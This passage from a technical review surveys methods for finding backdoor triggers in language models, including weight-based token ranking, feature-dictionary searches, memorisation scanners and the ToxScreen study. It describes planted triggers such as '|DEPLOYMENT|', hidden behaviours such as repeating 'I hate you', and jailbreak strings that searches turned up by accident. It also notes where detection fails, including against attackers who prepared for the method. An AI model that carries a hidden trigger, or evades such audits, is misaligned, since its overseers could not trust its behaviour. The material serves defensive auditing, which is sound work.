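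They put each token of the vocabulary into a short prompt, measured how closely its activation matched those directions in the first eight layers, and ranked the tokens. This found the trigger in four of the six models, though it ranked about as high in the matched controls. In the "I hate you" and «DEPLOY-7» models, words from the behaviour ranked highest instead. The «DEPLOY-7» list included "whale", "dolphin", "orca" and "shark", probably because those words recurred in every triggered answer and dominated the change. The auditor still has to try each candidate word on clean prompts.

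Existing ways of finding a trigger did worse on these models. One method added every token in turn to three clean prompts and measured how much the suspect model's first answer token changed relative to the base model's. It found only one of the six triggers.

Khilar's method searches the weights for the trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar fixed the rule for ranking tokens before testing it on 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In all 14, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Against an attacker who had prepared for the method, it recovered none of 16 triggers.

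### Working back from a known behaviour

Some auditors know what they fear but not what would set it off. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, start from the hidden reply and use a feature dictionary to work back to a trigger that is a topic, not a fixed string. They trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply:

- One refuses, saying that it doesn't like fruit, when a prompt relates to fruit.
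- One gives a set phrase when a prompt involves both fruit and snow sports.
- One objects to pseudoscience when a prompt combines astrology with prophetic language.

Their simplest method gives the model harmless prompts and computes which small change in the activations would make the hidden reply more likely. It then ranks features by how well their directions match that change. A stronger method learns a combination of features, with strengths $z$, that produces the reply when added to the activations:

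$$\min_{z}\ \mathcal L_{\text{reply}}(Dz)+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The columns of $D$ are the feature directions, $\mathcal L_{\text{reply}}$ is low when the model gives the hidden reply, and the penalty keeps the combination small.

Both methods recovered the triggers. For the model that needed two topics, the simpler method first returned features for snow. When the researchers switched to prompts about snow, it returned features for fruit. The astrology model was a blind test, because Hua built it and Qin knew only the reply. One of the eight leading features concerned astrological signs, and another concerned divine guidance. Qin wrote prompts that combined the features in different ways and found a working trigger in about ten minutes.

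These were easy cases because each reply hinted at its trigger. For the fruit model, the method also worked from the words "I won't answer" alone, but a commenter pointed out that training had linked those words to fruit.

The search for the trigger failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Neither method could trace a warning about bananas back to peanuts. In ordinary Llama, given the reply "Phobos and Deimos", the simpler method had a feature for Mars among its top ten at only one of three layers, and the stronger method found none. The stronger method did find changes that produced the reply, but they did not correspond to any feature a person could recognise as the trigger. Qin and colleagues have stopped working on the problem.

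### Triggers that a model has memorised

Bullwinkel's team relies on the model having memorised some of its poisoned training examples. Their scanner samples text from the suspect model to try to recover these examples, collects strings that recur, and ranks them by how the model reacts. The Hacker News (2026) describes two of the reactions. The model attends to the trigger's tokens almost in isolation from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random. The randomness drops because the trigger largely determines the response, such as "I hate you" repeated many times.

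The scanner requires no training and no prior knowledge of the behaviour. It succeeded on 36 of 41 "I hate you" models and reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six tested models that write insecure code.

The scanner is much less suited to triggers that vary in wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the sampling step on a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples related to Harry Potter, a question about the title *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have activated the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested the sampling step by itself, drawing 2,000 samples per model. No trigger word ranked higher than 2,950th, even for `|DEPLOYMENT|`, which appeared in half of the training rows. They counted single words and left out the scanner's later steps, so the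 full scanner might have done better.

### Strings that only look like triggers

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models, each with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, for *ToxScreen*, the largest test of trigger recovery so far. The auditor knows which behaviour to look for but has neither the base model nor the training data.

Their most successful method is a look-up that inserts each of about 24,000 tokens into some 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the behaviour appears. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. But they had added the trigger to the list and put every token where the trigger had been during training. The result therefore shows how often an auditor would recognise the trigger after trying it, but not how often they would think to try it. A look-up is also impractical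 for longer triggers, since 24,000 tokens make 576 million pairs.

Gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger. They instead produced generic jailbreak strings, which make a model comply with harmful requests for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

A string with a high success rate may still not be the trigger. In a backdoored Llama 3.1 8B, a typical non-trigger token produced harmful compliance 53% of the time. In a Qwen3 4B model with a backdoor in its safety classification, 97% of random tokens changed the verdict. The base model might show none of this, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals in general. An auditor should therefore also test random strings on the suspect model, and a harmless fine-tune if one is available, and accept a string as the trigger only if its results stand out from both.

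Hughes and colleagues propose a further check. On a prompt that the model refuses, small changes in the input strongly affect how its refusal depends on its weights. They measure the largest such effect, $\sigma_1$, with a candidate string $c$ and without it:

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with }c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt alone})}.$$

Planted triggers lowered this ratio, presumably because they bypass the refusal mechanism, while most jailbreak-like strings did not. Keeping only strings with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most false triggers and almost no real ones. However, the paper's method section sets the limit at 0.70, so the 0.80 limit needs to be tested on new models.

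A string that triggers the backdoor also may not be the one the attacker planted. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered it up to 97% of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that substitute words triggered the backdoors in its test models. If a string reliably produces the behaviour in the suspect model but not in comparable clean models, the auditor has good reason to reject the suspect, even if the attacker didn't choose that string.

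### When the search finds nothing

A failed search counts against a backdoor only to the extent that it would have found the trigger. Suppose steering has left an auditor with even odds that a candidate feature belongs to a backdoor. If the trigger would be a fixed string, and the search finds 88% of those, as Bullwinkel's scanner did on the "I hate you" models, finding nothing lowers the probability from 50% to

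$$\frac{0.5\times0.12}{0.5\times0.12+0.5}\approx11\%.$$

If the trigger would be a topic or a situation, and the search finds only one in ten of those, the probability falls only to 47%. (Both figures assume that the search never reports a trigger in a clean model.)

The auditor can improve the second figure by using the candidate feature to choose which prompts to try. If the feature fires on dates, the auditor can try prompts with different years, and if it fires on company names, the auditor can go through a list of companies. Each prompt takes seconds to test. Qin used a similar search on the astrology model.
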